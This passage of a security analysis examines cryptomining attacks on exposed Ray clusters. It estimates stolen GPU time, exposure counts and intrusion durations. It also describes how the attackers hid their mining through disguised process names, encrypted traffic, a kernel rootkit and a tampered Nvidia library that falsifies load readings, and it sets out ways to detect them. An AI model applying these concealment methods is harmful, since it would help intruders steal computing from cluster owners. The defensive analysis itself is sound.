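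TeamPCP continued to attack Ray for a while. Assaf Morag of the security firm Flare reported in February 2026 that a TeamPCP worm had targeted exposed Ray dashboards in December 2025, along with Docker, Kubernetes and Redis servers. KELA's *TeamPCP (UNC6780)* describes a script, linked to the group, that searches cloud providers' addresses for open Docker interfaces and Ray clusters. Neither account gives the number of Ray clusters the group entered. By March 2026 the group had turned to open-source software, where a single stolen password could give access to thousands of companies.

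Oligo's statements about 2026 are hard to reconcile. In the abstract of a June conference talk, Elbaz and Lumelsky (2026) say that the campaign "remains active and continues to expand", but also that evidence had enabled researchers "to stop the attack in real time". Perhaps the researchers had stopped one attack while others continued. The abstract's figure of about 230,000 exposed servers is the same as in the November report, so it probably isn't based on a new scan.

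On August 26, 2026, Australian police arrested and charged two men whom they accuse of belonging to TeamPCP. Otto's *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged* (2026) reports that the case concerns the attacks on open-source software. The charges include altering data without permission and handling the proceeds of crime, but Otto doesn't mention Ray or mining.

Other attackers were still using the same entry point that autumn. In late October 2026, the security company Elastic observed an intruder using a Ray job agent to bring in an altered Nvidia library. The intruder sent a list of the machine's GPUs to an outside server and then opened a remote command line. The Hacker News reports that the intruder's control program could start XMRig for CPU mining or SRBMiner-MULTI for GPU mining. Elastic tracks this as a separate operation, REF3364.

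## How much accelerator time was taken

No public source gives a measured total of the accelerator-hours that hijackers diverted. Cluster owners could work out their own losses from GPU telemetry, but no victim of either ShadowRay campaign seems to have published any. Outsiders have published counts of exposed servers, prices for the machines and attackers' mining-pool rankings. In some related crimes, the police or a court put a monetary value on the theft. These figures allow only a rough estimate of the likely scale, and no source has combined them to make one.

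### How many Ray servers were exposed

Lumelsky and Elbaz put the number of exposed Ray servers at over 200,000 in one part of their November 2025 report and over 230,000 in another. They contrasted this with the few thousand that Oligo had observed in 2024 and, in a caption under their world map, called the change a "10x increase". These figures are inconsistent, because a rise to 200,000 from somewhere between 2,000 and 5,000 would have been 40- to 100-fold.

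The starting figure of a few thousand is also doubtful. Oligo counted about 500 exposed addresses in March 2024 and Censys counted 315, so the "thousands" were probably nodes. But the 2025 figures come from Shodan, which counts what it can reach from the internet. If addresses were counted both times, the increase would be at least 400-fold in 20 months.

An academic scan from between those dates gives some reason for doubt. In *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, Hou, Han and colleagues (2025) used FOFA, a search engine similar to Shodan, to look for 15 kinds of AI software. They found 320,102 services, of which only 365 were Ray Serve. That number can't replace Shodan's, because they searched port 8000 for pages titled "Ray Serve", which many Ray clusters don't have, and not port 8265 for the dashboard.

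Their totals for other programs are more useful. They found 155,423 Ollama servers, 37,242 of Open WebUI and 24,531 of Jupyter. A hobbyist can install Ollama on a home computer in a few minutes, while Ray is mainly for people who have a cluster to run. It would be surprising if the internet had more exposed Ray servers than exposed Ollama servers. (The two search engines work differently and the counts are seven months apart, so it isn't impossible.)

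| Source | Date | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oligo, speaking to TechTarget | March 2024 | Exposed Ray addresses | About 500 |
| Censys | March 28, 2024 | Hosts with an exposed Ray dashboard | 315 |
| Hou and colleagues | April 20, 2025 | Pages titled "Ray Serve" on port 8000 | 365 |
| Lumelsky and Elbaz | November 2025 | Ray servers, according to Shodan | Over 200,000 or over 230,000 |

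The 2025 total includes honeypots, and Shodan may also have mistaken other systems for Ray. The SANS Internet Storm Center, a group that monitors attacks, reported a sudden jump in Shodan's count of honeypots on a Chinese academic network. Shodan classed about 600 of the network's public addresses as honeypots in February and March, and more than 7.5 million in April. The writer thought at least part of the jump was probably a false positive. Nothing connects that episode with Ray, but it shows how far a Shodan count can rise without anyone installing new servers.

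A random sample would settle much of this. Hou and colleagues drew samples from each category on their list, large enough to estimate a proportion to within five percentage points, and checked how those services responded. Lumelsky and Elbaz say only that they had confirmed "a portion" of the 200,000 Ray servers as vulnerable or compromised, which could mean 200 servers or 100,000.

Some later writers counted exposed servers as compromised ones. Hive Pro, a security company, wrote in an advisory that the campaign used Ray's missing login "to compromise over 200,000 exposed Ray servers globally". *InferD* is even less precise. Just after citing the scan of 320,102 services, it describes attackers as having exploited Ray "at this scale", although Oligo counted hundreds of clusters in the first campaign.

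Toyama recorded 803 attempts to exploit Ray's missing login in the last quarter of 2025, with 45 in October, 386 in November and 372 in December. It had seen only a few in 2024, so attackers were trying more often. However, attempts are also a poor count of victims, because one attacker can make hundreds of them and a record of an attempt doesn't show that a cluster ran the job.

For compromised clusters, then, the only usable number is Oligo's "hundreds" from the first campaign. The second has no published count.

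### The valuation of almost a billion dollars

In its 2024 report, Oligo Security estimated that the machines and computing power that "might have been compromised" were worth "almost a billion USD", but it doesn't show how it reached this sum. The only price it gives is for a GPU machine rented from Amazon, which it says "can reach" $858,480 a year. That works out to $98 an hour for continuous use.

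At $858,480 a year per machine, a billion dollars would rent about 1,165 machines for a year. If each had eight GPUs, which is common for the largest cloud machines, that would be about 9,300 GPUs at $12.25 an hour each.

Oligo may instead have multiplied by the time the attackers had to use the hardware, which it said was at least seven months. It dated its first evidence of an attack to September 5, 2023, 203 days before the report of March 26, 2024. Renting one machine for that long at $98 an hour costs about $477,000, so a billion dollars would cover about 2,100 machines. Either number fits Oligo's description of hundreds of clusters, so a billion dollars is not an absurd price for everything the attackers could have reached.

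Oligo's estimate is far too high as a measure of theft. Oligo used the price of a top machine, but the one compromised machine whose GPUs it identifies had A6000s, which are not the most expensive data-center models. It based the estimate on clusters observed "in the last few weeks alone", but the only price it quotes is for a whole year. The estimate also counts machines that "might have been compromised", which includes machines that never ran an attacker's code.

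Changing only the price and the period greatly reduces the total. Oligo itself later put the rent of an A100 at $3 to $4 an hour, a quarter to a third of $12.25. The first miner it noticed dated from February 21, 2024, 34 days before it published.

| What 9,300 GPUs would cost to rent | List-price value |
|---|---|
| For a year at $12.25 an hour | About $1 billion |
| For a year at $3 to $4 an hour | $240–330 million |
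| For 34 days at $3 to $4 an hour | $23–30 million |

The last row is correct only if all 9,300 GPUs existed, an attacker controlled each of them from the first day, and they did nothing but mine. The total would then be 7.6 million diverted accelerator-hours. Most of the mining pools that Oligo listed were for coins that CPUs mine best, so the true number for those 34 days was probably much smaller.

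### A thousand nodes for $3–4 million a year

The second campaign can be checked more closely because Lumelsky and Elbaz priced a single cluster, the one with more than a thousand active nodes. They give its list price as over $3 million a year in one passage and $4 million in another.

$4 million a year divided among a thousand nodes is $4,000 per node, or about 46 cents an hour. The cluster had more than a thousand nodes, so the average was a little lower. By the researchers' figure, a single A100 costs at least six times as much, so most of the nodes almost certainly had no GPU or only a small, cheap one.

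The cluster could have included a few expensive nodes even if the average node was cheap. But if the owner had spent the whole sum on A100s, it would have rented between 86 of them (for $3 million, at $4 an hour) and 152 (for $4 million, at $3 an hour) for a year. So the largest victim that Oligo described had at most about 150 A100s, and quite possibly none.

Quoting the price per year also makes a short theft look large. If the attackers alone kept the CPUs on 60% of this cluster fully loaded for the eight days between their move to GitHub and the report's publication, they would have taken computing time worth $39,000 to $53,000 at list prices. That is a serious loss for a small company, but it is about a hundredth of the quoted annual price, and it may have included no accelerator time.

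Oligo also found A100s on other compromised machines, so the attackers could access expensive hardware, although the price of the thousand-node cluster isn't evidence of this.

### Converting a pool ranking into hardware

Mining records are better evidence than prices because pools record the work miners have done. When a pool publishes an account's hash rate, converting it to hardware is simple. For example, an account with 220,000 hashes per second on RandomX could be using ten desktop CPUs at 22,000 each, the speed CoinCalculators lists for the Ryzen 9 5950X. It could also be using 40 RTX 4090 graphics cards at 5,500 each, though few people would choose to mine RandomX on those cards.

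In the first campaign, Oligo Security found one attacker's account ranked 148th out of 3,216 at MiningOcean, a pool for the coin Zephyr, and pointed out that this was in the top 5%. Oligo did not publish a mining rate, but the rank limits the account's possible share of the pool's work. If the 147 accounts above it each did at least as much work, it did at most 1/148 of the total, or about 0.7%.

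The pool's total for early 2024 is missing, but later figures give some idea of the range. In December 2025, CryptUnit, a site that compares mining income, listed MiningOcean with 371 miners and 16.6 million hashes per second, an average of about 45,000 per miner. 2Miners' *Zephyr Mining Pool*, a page for a competing pool, showed 432 miners and 1.70 million hashes per second in May 2026, an average of about 3,900.

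With 3,216 miners, those averages give a pool total of 13 million to 144 million hashes per second. The limit for the attacker's account is then 86,000 to 970,000 hashes per second, which is the output of 4 to 44 fast desktop CPUs. It would take fewer machines with many-core server processors to reach that rate.

The calculation could be wrong because the miners may have been bigger in 2024. Pools change quickly, and MiningBoard's *ZEPH Pools de minería* shows MiningOcean down to 4.16 million hashes per second by June 2026. The attackers may also have used other accounts, and the leaderboard may have ranked miners by something other than their current speed. Still, even if the pool had been ten times as large as the higher estimate, the account would have represented at most about 440 desktop CPUs, far less computing power than thousands of servers could provide.

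Since Zephyr uses RandomX, the account probably represents few or no accelerator-hours. It shows how much CPU power one attacker had, which is useful mainly for checking claims about the number of machines.

ShadowRay 2.0's ranking is harder to convert into a hash rate. Lumelsky and Elbaz reported that the attackers reached first place among more than 100 miners in a new pool, and that the attackers' hash rate kept rising until the researchers reported the account to GitHub. The top miner has at least an average share, so in a pool of 100 it could have anywhere from 1% to nearly all of the hash rate. Total hash rate also varies widely among pools of about this size. CryptUnit's list for Zephyr includes HashVault, with 86 miners and 1.61 million hashes per second. Another pool, Solopool, had six times that hash rate with only 29 miners. First place in HashVault could have taken anything from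 one desktop CPU to more than 70.

First place among 100 can't be converted into a number of machines without knowing the coin and the pool's total hash rate. If the pool was the Zano one whose address appeared in one of the attackers' scripts, the attackers were mining on GPUs. The researchers could probably have read the attackers' hash rate on the same page as the rank, and publishing it would have given the best available estimate of stolen GPU time.

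### What mining earns and what the machines cost

Victims lose far more than attackers gain, so small mining earnings don't prove that little computing time was stolen. The gap is widest on expensive GPUs.

On the day recorded on its page, 2Miners paid its 432 Zephyr miners a total of $43, or about $25 a day for each million hashes per second. At that rate, a desktop CPU running at 22,000 hashes per second would have earned 56 cents a day, and an RTX 4090 on the same algorithm would have earned 14 cents. CryptUnit listed nearly the same rate in December 2025, at $103 a day for 4 million hashes per second. Renting an A100 costs $72 to $96 a day.

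A GPU earns more from coins designed for GPUs, but still very little. In June 2026, MiningBoard put the income from a million hashes per second of MeowPow, a variant of Ravencoin's algorithm, at $0.006 a day. An A100 computing 100 million hashes per second, more than fast consumer cards usually reach on similar algorithms, would earn $0.60 a day, less than 1% of its rent. It would need 12 billion hashes per second to cover the cheaper rental price. An H100 is faster, but not a hundred times faster, and it costs more to rent.

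Renting an A100 to mine these coins would lose money, but an attacker pays nothing for the hardware, so 60 cents a day from each of a thousand GPUs brings in $600 a day. The owner loses over $70,000 a day at list price if the GPUs were rented for the mining or would otherwise have been busy. If they would have been idle, the owner loses mostly the price of the electricity.

This makes it risky to estimate accelerator time from the balance of an attacker's wallet. Sysdig found about $700 in the Ravencoin wallet from the Open WebUI attack. At 60 cents per GPU per day, $700 would be about 1,170 GPU-days, or 28,000 GPU-hours. But Ravencoin's price and mining difficulty were different at the time, the cards were probably not A100s, and the attacker may have withdrawn earlier earnings. Any of these could change the estimate by a factor of ten.

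### Cases with police or court figures

The best-tested figures come from the two cases below, in which people defrauded or broke into cloud services. Neither involved an exposed machine-learning cluster, but both show how much one person can take.

Charles Parks, a Nebraska man who promoted himself online as a cryptocurrency expert, obtained more than $3.5 million of computing from two cloud providers between January and August 2021. He used it to mine nearly $1 million of Ether, Litecoin and Monero. According to *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York), he opened accounts under several names, persuaded the providers to raise his limits and didn't pay the bills. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison.

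Parks got about 28 cents of cryptocurrency for each dollar of computing. This is much higher than the rates of 2025 and 2026, probably in part because miners could still earn Ether with GPUs in 2021. It is also the most reliable ratio available, since it comes from a criminal case and covers eight months of mining rather than one day's prices. At $3 to $4 an hour, $3.5 million would rent about 0.9 to 1.2 million A100-hours. Parks must have used fewer accelerator-hours than that, because some of his mining was for Monero. The press release doesn't say which machines he used.

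In January 2024, Ukrainian police arrested a 29-year-old man whom they accuse of mining more than $2 million of cryptocurrency on other people's cloud accounts. According to SecurityWeek's *Hacker Behind $2 Million Cryptocurrency Mining Scheme Arrested in Ukraine*, the police say he guessed the passwords of over 1,500 accounts and created more than a million virtual computers. In a statement reproduced in a Council of Europe digest, Europol puts the sum at €1.8 million and says a cloud provider worked with investigators for months to find him.

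The million computers produced $2 million, or $2 each. Most of them must have been small or run only briefly, since a cloud customer can create or delete a virtual computer in seconds. The number of machines alone is therefore a poor measure of a campaign. If the suspect got the same return as Parks, the computing was worth about $7 million, but the police have published no such figure. Europol noted that servers and power typically cost more than mining brings in, which is consistent with the Parks case and the rates above.

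A botnet that infected over 3,400 servers in 2026, most of them apparently running AI tools, more closely resembles the hijacking of machine-learning clusters. Black Lotus Labs, the research group of the network company Lumen, has tracked it since April 2026 and calls its malware PoeLLM. Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say* reports that the botnet installs XMRig and a second miner called Iron. Contact with the mining service Kryptex was the most common feature of the first 900 victims, which is good evidence that many of them were mining.

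The count of victims is therefore unusually reliable, but it doesn't show how much accelerator time was taken, since many of the LiteLLM servers may have had no GPU. *33K Exposed LiteLLM Deployments*, from the security company Hunt.io, counted 33,688 LiteLLM installations on the internet in 2026, about ten times the number of PoeLLM's victims. According to MiningBoard, Kryptex's Zephyr pool ran at only 1.78 million hashes per second in June 2026, about the rate of 80 desktop CPUs. Most of the botnet's work must have gone to other coins, unless the infected machines were slow or stayed infected only briefly.

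### Low, central and high estimates

The estimates below cover the two ShadowRay campaigns, because Oligo's reports provide at least some of the numbers. They leave out Kubeflow, Jupyter and PoeLLM because no one has published GPU counts for them.

| Estimate | First campaign (accelerator-hours) | ShadowRay 2.0 (accelerator-hours) | Deciding assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,000 | 1,000 | GPU miners ran on a handful of machines and soon stopped |
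| Central | 200,000 | 180,000 | About 30 clusters in each campaign mined on their GPUs |
| High | 117 million | 66 million | 3,000 servers in each campaign had eight GPUs, and all of them mined throughout |

The low estimate assumes that five machines with eight GPUs each mined for one day in each campaign, or 960 GPU-hours per campaign. Oligo has shown only that attackers started NBMiner in the first campaign and had Rigel and a Zano pool address in the second, and the estimate is consistent with both findings. An even lower estimate could be justified, because neither report includes GPU readings that prove a miner was using the chips.

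The central estimate is based on 300 compromised clusters in the first campaign, of which one in ten is assumed to have mined on its GPUs. The 300 is consistent with Oligo's description of "hundreds". The one in ten is a guess, based on most of the identifiable pools being for coins that are better mined on CPUs. If the attacker used one machine with eight GPUs in each of those 30 clusters for 34 days, the total is about 196,000 GPU-hours.

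There is no count of clusters for ShadowRay 2.0, so the central estimate again assumes 30. The attackers tried to run their code on every node, and it seems reasonable to assume four machines per cluster with eight GPUs each. They had a GPU miner for the eight days of the second phase, so the estimate for this campaign is about 184,000 accelerator-hours. Together the two campaigns come to 380,000 accelerator-hours, worth $1.1 million to $1.5 million at A100 prices. That is less than half of what Parks took by himself. The estimate could easily be ten times too high or too low, mostly because nobody knows how many clusters ran a GPU miner or for how long.

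The high estimate assumes that Oligo's "thousands" of compromised servers were 3,000 machines with eight GPUs each, and that all of them mined for the full 203 days from Oligo's first evidence of an attack to the 2024 report. For ShadowRay 2.0, it assumes the same number of machines over the 115 days from the earliest dated command to the November 2025 report. The total is 183 million GPU-hours. Taking the billion-dollar valuation literally gives a figure in the same range, about 82 million for the first campaign.

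The pool ranking makes the high estimate very hard to believe. If 3,000 servers had each mined Zephyr at the speed of one desktop CPU, together they would have produced 66 million hashes per second. A single account with that hash rate could rank as low as 148th only if the whole pool produced at least 9.8 billion hashes per second, nearly 600 times MiningOcean's total in December 2025. The attackers could have split the work among several accounts and pools, but an account with even a tenth of it would probably have ranked near the top.

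All three estimates are small beside the world's supply of AI chips. In *AI Chip Sales*, the research group Epoch AI measures that supply in H100-equivalents. It compares each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second with an H100's, so an older chip such as the A100 counts for less than one. Most of its estimates could be off by about half in either direction, and they include chips that customers have received but not yet switched on.

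The central estimate of 380,000 accelerator-hours equals 43 accelerators running continuously for a year. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, of which 43 is about 3 in every million.

The world's stock of AI computing capacity was much smaller during the first campaign. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, it tripled in 2025, and 2.7 times as much capacity was installed that year as in 2024. Working backwards from 15 million gives about 5 million at the start of 2025 and 1.3 million at the start of 2024. The high estimate of 24,000 GPUs mining at once would have been just under 2% of the world's capacity at the time, and the central estimate of 240 GPUs about 0.02%.

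The world's total AI computing capacity in 2026 is less certain. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) cites a July estimate by Epoch AI that more than 60 of the largest data centers have a capacity of about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of what the world has deployed. That implies a total of 44 million, which looks high, perhaps because some of those data centers were still under construction. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) puts the growth in computing capacity at 2.6 times a year, and at that pace 15 million in January would have grown to about 24 million by July. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports a similar growth rate for the chips sold each quarter. Even if each of PoeLLM's 3,400 victims had eight H100s, which is very unlikely, the botnet would have held about 0.1% of the 24 million.

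## How long intrusions lasted before detection

An estimate of stolen computing time has to assume how long the attackers held each machine, and the published durations run from 22 hours to 14 months. They are so far apart mainly because they measure different things:

- how long a control interface was open to the internet
- how long a campaign ran, from its first victim to its last
- how long an attacker held one particular machine
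- dwell time, from first access to detection

Dwell time is the time between an attacker's entry and its detection. If an owner exposes a Ray dashboard to the internet on January 1, an attacker enters on March 1, and a researcher warns the owner on March 11, the dwell time is ten days, although the port has been open for 69. If the owner takes five more days to remove the attacker, the attacker has held the machine for 15 days. The campaign may have started before this intrusion, on someone else's cluster the previous autumn.

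### The seven months of the first Ray campaign

Oligo Security reported a duration of seven months for both the campaign as a whole and the compromise of some individual machines. Both periods start on September 5, 2023, 203 days (about 6.7 months) before its report, so "at least 7 months" is rounded up.

Part of the evidence is the public scan record of an address that had been accepting connections since that day. Oligo doesn't say whose address it was, and the record doesn't show how long anyone controlled a victim's machine. If the address was a victim's, the record shows when the port became reachable, or perhaps only when a scanning service first looked at it; if it was the attacker's, the record shows when the attacker's server was running.

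The reverse shell from the same day does show a break-in, probably on the same machine, since two unrelated findings would be unlikely to share a date. But the intruder could have left within the hour. Oligo publishes no evidence that an intruder was still there in March 2024 or had kept coming back, so it hasn't shown that a machine was compromised for seven months.

The first miner that Oligo noticed dates from 34 days before the report, so five weeks is a much better-supported figure for mining than seven months. This figure is the age of the campaign's mining, not the typical time a miner ran on one machine. Most of the miners Oligo found would have started later than the first, and owners or rivals may have removed earlier ones before Oligo looked.

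### Fourteen months and 22 hours

Lumelsky and Elbaz say ShadowRay 2.0 may have begun in September 2024, about 14 months before they published, but they don't identify the evidence for that date. Their Shodan graph of vulnerable servers starts in April 2024, but it counts open dashboards rather than intrusions. The earliest dated command is from less than four months before the report.

The researchers timed only one session, a reverse shell that had been open for 22 hours. They were watching jobs in real time, so the shell was probably still open, which would make 22 hours a minimum. The intrusion could also have outlasted the shell by weeks, since the attackers left login keys and a scheduled task that reinstalled their software. However, the machine may not have been mining for all of the 22 hours that the shell was open.

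In one Ray cluster described in the 2026 follow-up, remote connections to an attacker's address lasted 18 days, from October 15 to November 2, 2025. The dwell time was at least 18 days if the owner discovered the intruder and cut the connections. A rival attacker could also have cut them, in which case the owner may still have been unaware of the intrusion.

Lumelsky and Elbaz discovered the campaign in early November, after noticing Ray in some of Oligo's customers' systems and deciding to look at it again. They say the attackers had not targeted those customers. If those customers had used other software, the campaign might have gone unreported for longer, which would have changed every duration counted back from the report.

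### Faster detection on Kubeflow

Microsoft detected the Kubeflow attack of 2021 much sooner. According to Weizman, it saw mining containers start on many clusters at once towards the end of May, and he published his account on June 8, at most about two weeks later. Because the miners started simultaneously, Microsoft may have spotted them within hours, but Weizman doesn't give a detection time.

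The intrusions continued after the provider discovered them and were still spreading when Weizman published. He told owners how to search their clusters for the containers, so at least some owners probably hadn't yet found the miners.

| Case | Duration | What it measures | Basis | Who detected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, 2018 | About two business days | Time from warning to repair | RedLock's account | RedLock |
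| Kubeflow, 2020 | One to three months | Campaign to publication | April campaign, June report | Microsoft |
| Kubeflow, 2021 | Up to about two weeks | Burst of miners to publication | Dates in Weizman | Microsoft |
| Ray, 2023–2024 | "At least 7 months" | Campaign; claimed for some machines too | One reverse shell and a scan record | Oligo |
| Ray, 2024 | 34 days | First known miner to publication | Installation date | Oligo |
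| ShadowRay 2.0 | About 14 months | Possible length of campaign | None given | Oligo |
| ShadowRay 2.0 | 22 hours | Age of one remote session | Observation of a running job | Oligo |
| ShadowRay 2.0 | 18 days | Connections from one cluster | Connection dates | Oligo |

None of these figures is a complete dwell time. The 18 days come closest, but the attackers may have entered before October 15, and the date the owner found out is unknown.

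### How this compares with other break-ins

The usual benchmark for dwell time comes from Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm. According to its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), median dwell time in the firm's 2025 investigations was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The increase came largely from espionage and from North Korean IT workers who got jobs under false identities. Each group had a median of 122 days.

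The 14-day figure is not a reliable estimate for hijacked clusters, because Mandiant's figures cover targeted attacks that its consultants investigated. Companies that find a miner on a training server will often just delete it, and few would pay for a full investigation.

In 14% of Mandiant's cases, victims learned of the intrusion from the attackers. The share was 44% for ransomware, because extortionists have to make contact to get paid. Cryptocurrency miners earn more by staying unnoticed, which should make their intrusions last longer than ransomware attacks. But mining also keeps processors busy all day, which is easier for the owner to notice than a spy copying a few files a week. It isn't obvious which effect is stronger.

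Mandiant's clients first found evidence of an intrusion themselves in 52% of cases, and outsiders told them in 34%. The median dwell time was nine days when victims detected the intrusion and 25 days when outsiders reported it. The known Ray cases look more like the second group, since Oligo found them and told the owners.

Seven months would be a long intrusion for any of these groups, but it is possible. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) mentions dwell times of nearly 400 days for BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that spies install on network equipment. A few clusters might well have hosted an intruder from September 2023 to March 2024, but it would be much more surprising if this was typical.

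Kutscher also points out that many organizations keep logs for only 90 days, which is too short to show how such a long intrusion began. An owner with 90 days of logs whom Oligo warned on March 26, 2024, could have looked back only to late December 2023. If the oldest log already contained signs of the intruder, the owner would know only that the dwell time was at least 90 days.

Some attackers also tamper with logs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cryptominer Abuses Linux PAM to Hide From SOC Analysts* describes a mining attack, analyzed by the security firm Group-IB, in which the intruders stopped the machine's logging services and altered its login records. They also left scheduled tasks in accounts that nobody monitored, so the malware would return after an administrator cleaned the main account. An investigator who found only the reinfection would date the break-in too late.

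### Why published cases can mislead in both directions

Published durations leave out most of the shortest intrusions, because an owner who finds and deletes a miner on the first day has little reason to tell anyone. They also leave out intrusions that nobody ever finds, many of which may be the longest. The first omission makes the published durations too long, and the second makes them too short.

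Checking clusters at a single point in time also overrepresents long intrusions. Suppose attackers enter 100 clusters over a year, at evenly spread times. In 90 of them the owner removes the intruder after one day, and in the other ten the intruder stays for 100 days. The median is one day. But a researcher who checks all the clusters on one day in the middle of the year will find, on average, about 0.25 short intrusions and 2.7 long ones, so long intrusions will make up over 90% of those in progress, compared with 10% of the year's total.

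The snapshot exaggerates how common long intrusions are. The researcher will also find them partway through, on average 50 days old with another 50 to go, so they will appear half as long as they really are.

Oligo's research was partly a snapshot of this kind, since it looked at dashboards that were open at the time. Ray's job histories reduce the problem because they can also list jobs that have ended. But many clusters exist only for one project, and the evidence is usually lost when the owner shuts one down.

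Correcting for this requires knowing how many intrusions are missing and how long they lasted. Cloud providers are in the best position to find out. A provider that recorded when each miner started and stopped on its machines could work out the actual distribution of durations, including the intrusions that lasted an hour.

### How the ShadowRay attackers avoided notice

The ShadowRay 2.0 attackers requested 60% of a cluster's CPUs. The request didn't limit how much CPU the miner used, but it could help them avoid detection by leaving some CPUs available for the owner's jobs. On a machine with 64 CPUs, it reserves 38 and leaves 26, so small jobs still start. If the attackers reserved all 64, the owner's next job would wait in the queue, and the owner would probably look for the reason.

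Requesting only 60% of the CPUs to hide the load should work best on a single machine. Ray has to fit each task on one node, so a single task that requested 60% of the CPUs in a cluster of ten equal machines would never start. The code that Lumelsky and Elbaz published doesn't show whether the attackers split the request into smaller tasks. Lumelsky and Elbaz found miners running at 99% CPU use, so the precaution didn't hide the load.

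The attackers also disguised the miner's name. One copy appeared in process lists as a Linux kernel worker, a routine operating system process. A large server may run hundreds of these. Other copies appeared as a DNS filter, a health monitor or the Python 3.6 interpreter. The Python name blends in on a Ray node, where nearly everything running is a Python program.

Illicit processes named after a kernel worker, a DNS filter or Python 3.6 fool people who skim a process list. A process can change its displayed name, but a real kernel worker has no program file on disk, and a DNS filter should not need to keep dozens of processors busy for days. Python 3.6 went out of support in 2021, so it is odd to find it on a cluster running a recent version of Ray.

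The attackers hid the traffic by encrypting the miner's connection to its pool and sending it through port 443, which secure websites use. A firewall that checks only port numbers would treat it as web browsing. The intruders in the Group-IB case also disguised their mining traffic, labeling it as coming from a Java program.

The attackers were much less careful with Ray itself. Their commands were in the job history, where the owners could have read them, as Oligo did. For someone who runs a small Ray cluster and knows which jobs to expect, checking the job history may be the quickest way to find an intruder.

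### A GPU at 0% with 23.9 GB in use

A100s showed 0% load with 23.9 GB of memory in use. Lumelsky and Elbaz attribute this to XMRig running as a subprocess, a program started by another program.

Starting a miner as a subprocess could hide it from Ray's scheduler, which tracks the GPUs that jobs have reserved. If a job reserves none and then starts a miner that uses all eight, the scheduler will still count eight free GPUs. But the load percentage would still include the miner's work, because it comes from Nvidia's software, which measures how much of the time the chip is working, whichever program is using it.

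The 0% load reading is at least as likely to come from an idle model as from a hidden miner. Mining would have shown up as load unless something altered the reading, and Lumelsky and Elbaz don't describe a tool that did so. The reading also covers a second or less, so one screenshot could have caught a pause.

### SANSAR and the altered Nvidia library

A year later, in late October 2026, Elastic observed an attacker who did alter the reading. The attacker entered through a Ray job agent and installed a toolkit called SANSAR. The Hacker News summarizes Elastic's report on how the toolkit works.

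After getting administrator rights, the intruder installed a rootkit in the kernel, the core of the operating system, under a name that makes it look like a heat-management driver. The rootkit hides chosen processes, folders and network connections from anyone who lists them on that machine. The intruder also put it in the boot image, the small temporary system that Linux loads before its normal files, so it can restart whenever the machine boots from that image, early enough to hide whatever starts after it.

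The rootkit hides the miner from ordinary process lists, but Nvidia's tools keep their own list of the programs using each GPU. They get it, along with the load, temperature and power readings, from NVML, Nvidia's management library. The intruder installed a wrapper, a piece of software that sits between the monitoring tools and the real library. When a tool asks for a reading, the wrapper passes back a changed answer:

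- The GPU load is always 0%.
- The temperature is a random value from 36 to 46 °C.
- The power is a random value from 100 to 200 watts.
- The list of programs leaves some out.

The altered copy of the library makes Nvidia's status program report false values. Other tools that load the same copy would report them too, probably including Ray's dashboard and any central monitoring the owner has set up. An administrator could therefore compare all three and find no discrepancy.

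An idle A100 usually draws about 50 watts, so a false reading of 0% load at 180 watts should look strange to someone who knows the hardware. Real chips also warm up and cool down gradually, so if the wrapper picks a new random temperature for each reading, a graph will show jumps too sudden to be real.

A larger problem for the attacker is the owner's own work. If the wrapper reports 0% all the time, it also reports 0% while the owner is training a model, which anyone who opened the status program would notice. The deception works best on machines that the owner has left idle. (The Hacker News mentions that SANSAR's control program maintains the wrapper, which could include switching it off, but doesn't say so.)

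SANSAR shows how far an attacker will now go to hide GPU use, but not how common this is. It also makes older evidence harder to interpret. Investigators used to be able to treat a reading of 0% GPU use as fairly good evidence that nobody was mining on the GPU. If an intruder has had administrator rights on the machine, that reading is no longer reliable, and neither is a dwell time calculated from the day the load rose.

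### What an intruder on the machine can't change

Electricity use is the hardest thing to hide if someone measures it outside the machine. An H100 can draw up to 700 watts, so the GPUs in an eight-GPU server can draw 5,600 watts. SANSAR would report between 800 and 1,600 watts. Even if a miner drew only half the maximum, a meter on the rack's power supply would show at least 1,200 watts more than SANSAR reported.

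In a company's own data center, the people who watch that meter often work in a different department from those who train the models, and in a rented one they work for a different company. The cloud provider can see that a server is drawing several kilowatts, but a GPU server normally draws that much when a customer is training a model. The customer knows that no training is running but sees only the false readings, so the two would have to compare what they know to detect the intrusion.

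Cloud bills do not always reveal an intrusion. Providers usually charge for each hour a machine is rented, whether or not it is busy, so a miner on a machine the owner already rents adds nothing to the bill. The bill rises if the attacker's jobs make Ray rent extra nodes, or if the attacker uses stolen keys to rent new ones. The finance department may notice the increase at the end of the month, in which case the intrusion has lasted several weeks before anyone starts looking for it.

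Network records kept outside the cluster can catch a miner within minutes. Mining sends too little data to stand out by volume, but its connections last a long time and go to servers the cluster's owner has no reason to contact. SANSAR's rootkit can remove a connection from the machine's own list but not from a router's log. The toolkit receives commands through Tor, a network that hides which computers are communicating, and includes a tool that disguises Tor traffic. It also includes a separate backdoor that gets its server's address from a program on the Ethereum blockchain. Few training clusters need Tor or Ethereum, so a firewall that allowed only approved destinations would block most of this traffic.

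Cluster users can detect a hidden miner by timing a calculation whose normal speed they know. If it takes twice as long on a GPU reported as idle, something else is running there. This works even if an altered library hides the miner, because the miner still uses computing power. In practice, users whose training runs slow down usually suspect their own code first, then the data storage or the network. A miner that runs only when the GPUs are idle won't slow anything.

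Antivirus software on the cluster can help but is easy to evade. When Lumelsky and Elbaz submitted the miner from ShadowRay 2.0's second phase to VirusTotal, 37 of the site's 65 scanners did not flag it.

Finding a miner doesn't show when the intrusion began or whether it is over. Mandiant reports that the median delay before one criminal group passed its access to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. It therefore advises companies to treat minor alerts as urgent. The detection of a miner is a typical minor alert, and whoever installed the miner may not be the only intruder on the machine.

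### Monitoring that strangers can read or crash

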